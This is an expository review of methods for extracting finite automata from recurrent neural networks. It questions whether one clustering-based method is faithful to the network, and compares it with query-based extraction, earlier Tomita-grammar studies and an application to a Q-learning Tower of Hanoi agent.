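Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues define interpretability as the capacity to break a black box down into its inner mechanisms, without necessarily understanding them. Explainability is the final stage, where people fully understand how the black box works and can describe this in terms others follow. According to the slides of *Modeling Implicit Learning*, an explanation is always for a particular audience. A graph of forty numbered states may help an engineer who is debugging the network but mean nothing to a customer. The researchers limit their work to interpretability.

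They also distinguish global from local interpretability. A global account explains the whole logic of a model, for example by replacing a complicated function with a simple linear one that behaves similarly, while a local account explains a single decision. Either may be an approximation.

Methods also differ in how much they use the network's internals. Decompositional methods, including the one from Bordeaux, extract parts of the rules from the hidden layers after training and combine them. Pedagogical methods use only the network's outputs for chosen inputs.

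### One prediction at a time

The researchers claim that their automaton explains single predictions and that it can stand in for the whole network on a given dataset. These claims rest on different graphs. The graphs used to explain predictions come from about 30 hidden patterns and were not minimised, while the automata the researchers tested on new strings come from 5,000 patterns and were minimised.

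A graph with long labels shows which opening sequences lead to the same node. If BTXS and BPVV both lead to the same node, the network was in a similar internal state after each, which can't be learned from the grammar alone.

The graph doesn't show the network's prediction, though. The edge labels and final nodes come from the test strings, and the program never reads the output layer. If the network wrongly predicted V after BTXS, the graph would look the same. A reader who wants to know why the network made a mistake would first have to find the mistake some other way.

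*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) avoids this problem. It studies how a recurrent network learns to track whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. The extracted automaton has one state for each distinct hidden vector, and each state is labeled with the output the network computes from that vector, so a wrong output would appear in the graph.

### Does the automaton behave like the network?

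An automaton can substitute for a network only if the two agree, including when the network is wrong. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues didn't measure this agreement, which is called fidelity. They compared the automaton with the grammar, using only valid strings. They also write that their goal is to extract the rules in the sequences the network has processed, not to evaluate the network's behaviour. That goal is hard to reconcile with calling the automaton a substitute for the network.

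The network accepted over 99% of valid strings and rejected over 99% of invalid ones, so an automaton that matches the grammar must nearly match the network too. An automaton that accepts every valid string agrees with the network on at least 99% of them. But one that accepts 85%, the bottom of the reported range for the basic grammar with k above 100, can agree with the network on at most about 86%. Agreement on invalid strings can't be estimated, because nobody knows what the automata do with them.

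The reply also doesn't account for the network's errors. An automaton that copied the grammar perfectly would be wrong about the network on every string that the network gets wrong, and those strings matter most to an engineer checking a system before using it. The 99% accuracy applies to strings like those in the test, and is little evidence of accuracy on unusually long strings or on invalid strings with a single wrong symbol.

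Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, show how far the comparisons can diverge. They trained LSTMs and GRUs with 16 hidden units on 27 small languages. Then they compared each network with its language, each automaton with its network, and each automaton with the language. Three of their cases stand out:

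| Network | Valid strings | Network and language agree | Automaton and network agree | Automaton and language agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| GRU | Contain 00 | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| LSTM | Fifth symbol from the end is 1 | 99% | 68% | 68% |

The LSTM in the top row did not learn its language, and the automaton reproduces its mistakes. The automaton would therefore score poorly if it were compared only with the language, even though it matches the network closely. The network's other scores imply that it accepted practically every valid string and about as many invalid ones, as it would if it accepted every string of even length. Both the network and the automaton would have scored close to 100% on a test of valid strings alone.

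The automaton extracted from the GRU is closer to the language than to the GRU itself, so comparing it with the language overstates how faithful it is to the network. The LSTM in the bottom row is a reason for caution about the 99% argument. It was nearly perfect, but the extraction reached its ten-second limit and returned an automaton that matched neither the network nor the language.

For the other 25 of the 27 LSTMs, the automaton and the network agreed on 100% of the test strings, rounded to the nearest per cent.

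### Searching for disagreements

Wickramasinghe and colleagues built on a method that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) presented in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. The method uses L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown automaton through queries. L\* uses one kind of query to check whether a given string is valid and another to check whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the answer must include a string that proves it.

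A single string can be checked by running it through the trained network. Checking a whole automaton is harder because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a rough second automaton by dividing the network's state space into regions, starting with a single region. They trace both automata in parallel until the two disagree about a string, then run that string through the network. If the L\* automaton was wrong, they return the string to L\* as a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split the region that caused the error. Weiss and colleagues train a classifier to make the split, while Wickramasinghe and colleagues use a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting states, which needs less computation.

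This method uses the network's internal states to guide its search for counterexamples, so Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues are only partly right to class it as pedagogical and say that it ignores what happens inside the network. The more important difference from the Bordeaux method is that this one settles every disagreement by checking the network's output, so it aims at fidelity from the start.

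Weiss and colleagues tested the extraction method on strings with balanced parentheses, using networks that had made no errors on about 44,600 training strings. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of those strings. When the researchers looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, agreement was 87% for a GRU and 94% for an LSTM. The method's own search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted.

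Their LSTM for simple email addresses is the clearest case against trusting high accuracy. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the search found that it accepted "25.net" as an address. After about three minutes, the extraction method produced a candidate automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the method then ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

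The researchers could have queried the Bordeaux LSTM in the same way, because they already had a criterion for when it accepts a string and its seven-symbol alphabet is small enough for L\*.

### Had clustering already failed on LSTMs?

Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues present their method as filling a gap that *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) had exposed. Wang and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network on the seven Tomita grammars, clustered the hidden vectors with k-means, then built automata and minimised them. For each kind of network and each grammar, they extracted 130 automata, one for each k from 3 to 15 in each of ten training runs, and tested them on valid and invalid strings.

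On the simpler grammars, the LSTMs' automata approached or reached 100% accuracy as k grew. But the LSTMs failed on grammar 5, which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and on grammar 6, where the difference between the two numbers must be a multiple of three. In these grammars, changing any one digit of a valid string makes it invalid, so the network has to keep track of every digit. Only two designs that multiply input and hidden activity together gave correct automata for these grammars. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) has the same result.

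Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues propose using only the cell outputs as the remedy. But Wang and colleagues' LSTM equations define the hidden vector as exactly that output. Both teams therefore seem to have clustered the same quantity, and the choice can't explain why one team succeeded and the other failed.

The grammars are a likelier explanation. Wang and colleagues rank a grammar as more complex when the numbers of valid and invalid strings are closer to equal. In grammars 5 and 6, valid strings remain a fixed share of all strings at the lengths where they occur. In the Reber grammar, the number of valid strings grows by only about 47% with each added symbol, while the number of possible strings grows sevenfold. The measure applies to two-symbol alphabets, but by the same reasoning the Reber grammars would belong to the simpler group. Wang and colleagues also extracted good automata from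 that group using LSTMs.

Training may matter as well. Wang and colleagues corrected their networks once per string, for judging whether it was valid, while the Bordeaux network had to predict every next symbol. Recent work on word forms and spelling gives some support to the second approach. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) found that training on valid-or-invalid judgments didn't separate the hidden states well on difficult real data, so they trained their networks to produce an output at every step.

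Wang and colleagues also used fewer clusters. They stopped at 15, a number at which the Bordeaux method also did poorly, while the Bordeaux researchers went up to 500. With more clusters, some of the failed extractions might have succeeded. But the scores aren't comparable, because Wang and colleagues counted an automaton as correct only if it made no mistakes on valid or invalid strings, and the Bordeaux researchers tested theirs only on valid ones.

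So the Bordeaux result is compatible with the earlier failure. Wickramasinghe and colleagues come closer to an answer. Their method extracted automata that agreed on 100% of test strings with LSTMs trained on grammars 5 and 6. The information was recoverable from those LSTMs, though by querying, not by clustering alone.

### What does the network add?

To find the rules in a set of sequences, one could also learn an automaton directly from the sequences, without a network. Ginn and colleagues compared the two methods on real language data, aiming to produce transducers, which are automata that write an output as they read. One task was to turn a dictionary form and grammatical tags into an inflected word, such as "run" into "runs".

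Their direct method was OSTIA, an algorithm from 1993. It arranges the training examples in a tree and merges branches as long as no input ends up with two different outputs. The neural method begins much like the Bordeaux method, with k-means clustering of a recurrent network's hidden states. When a cluster has frequent but conflicting transitions for the same symbol, a classifier splits the cluster. The method drops rare transitions. Ginn and colleagues chose simple Elman networks over LSTMs, partly because of the failures Wang and colleagues had reported.

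On inflection, the neural method did better than OSTIA in 21 of 22 languages. In Tajik, it got 94% of new words right and OSTIA got none. The exception was Swahili, where it got 53% and OSTIA got 57%. Handwritten transducers did at least as well in every language, but writing one can take an expert about forty hours.

The network was useful in that study because it filled in missing examples. Ginn and colleagues gave it plausible inputs from outside the training set and used its outputs to build further transitions. In the Bordeaux research, the additional strings came from the grammar's generator, and the network's predictions weren't used to build the graph. The network was used only to determine which openings resemble each other.

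A much simpler program could make that judgment for the basic Reber grammar. Two consecutive symbols are enough to determine the position in the grammar, so merging all openings that end in the same two symbols would recover the rules exactly from a few hundred strings. The embedded grammar is a fairer test because the LSTM's memory could add something that a simple table can't. But the only way to see that would be to check how the automaton handles mismatched frames, which the researchers didn't test.

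A direct learner would still have difficulty with valid strings alone. OSTIA stops merging states when it finds a contradiction, and a list of valid strings with no outputs contains none, so it could merge everything into one state. Training a network to predict the next symbol gives a reason to keep states apart, because openings with different likely continuations need different predictions. This is a good argument for using a network on the electrical diagrams, but the network should be compared with direct methods that also use the frequencies of continuations, and Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

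### Larger networks

The Bordeaux network has eight cell outputs, and the networks on which Omlin and Giles demonstrated their grid method in 1996 also had eight hidden values. Weiss and colleagues point out that networks in practical use had hundreds or thousands. They tried the grid method on their own networks, with only two intervals per value. For 50 values, this division produces 2^50 boxes, about a million billion. After 1,000 seconds the extraction was still incomplete, often with more than 60,000 states.

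K-means avoids this explosion, but it still did badly in their experiments. With up to 100 clusters, it produced automata that roughly tracked the parentheses to a depth of three but also accepted some unbalanced strings. For the email network, it produced an automaton that rejected every string. The Bordeaux researchers used more than 100 clusters, but on a far smaller network and easier languages.

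A network with a large hidden state can still yield a small, accurate automaton. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata with ten states from GRUs with 500 hidden values per layer, and these agreed with the networks on at least 99.9% of test strings. The complexity of what the network has learned seems to matter more than the size of its hidden state. If its behaviour needs hundreds of states, a faithful automaton will be as hard to read as the network, and an automaton small enough to read will omit some of that behaviour.

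The electrical study used an alphabet of 25 symbols, one for each component, although draughtsmen also choose components by properties such as amperage. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract automata that can handle infinitely many possible inputs, including lists of decimal numbers. A similar method could in principle use the components' electrical properties directly.

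### From diagrams to agents

Chraibi Kaadoud's method has had at least two further uses. In one, a student applied it to sequences of Java code. The 2022 slides show the resulting automaton but don't include any measure of how well it matched the code or the network.

The larger project, *Explaining Aha! moments in artificial agents through IKE-XAI* (Chraibi Kaadoud et al., 2022), studies how a program's knowledge develops as it learns to solve the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The program learns by Q-learning, a form of trial and error that estimates the value of each possible move. The researchers record its moves at different stages of training, train a recurrent network on those moves, and extract an automaton from the network.

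The researchers ran the experiment with three, four and six disks. As the program needed fewer moves to finish, the number of nodes in the automata and the weights of the transitions changed, then later stabilised. They place the program's "Aha!" moment where its behaviour changes noticeably and the automata change with it, then stabilise.

This is a new use of the method, because the automaton is now meant to explain the Q-learning program rather than the recurrent network. Errors can enter when the network learns to predict the program's moves and again when the automaton is extracted from the network. If the network predicted 95% of the program's moves and the automaton matched the network on 95%, the automaton might match the program on only 90%. A difference between two automata is also evidence about the program only if retraining the network on the same moves produces much the same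 automaton.

With three disks, the puzzle has only 27 possible positions, and the starting position and list of moves determine every position the program visits. One could therefore easily check the finding by drawing the program's route directly as a graph, without a recurrent network, and seeing whether the same change appears at the same stage of training. Six disks give 729 positions, too many to take in at a glance, so a good summary by automaton would be more useful there.
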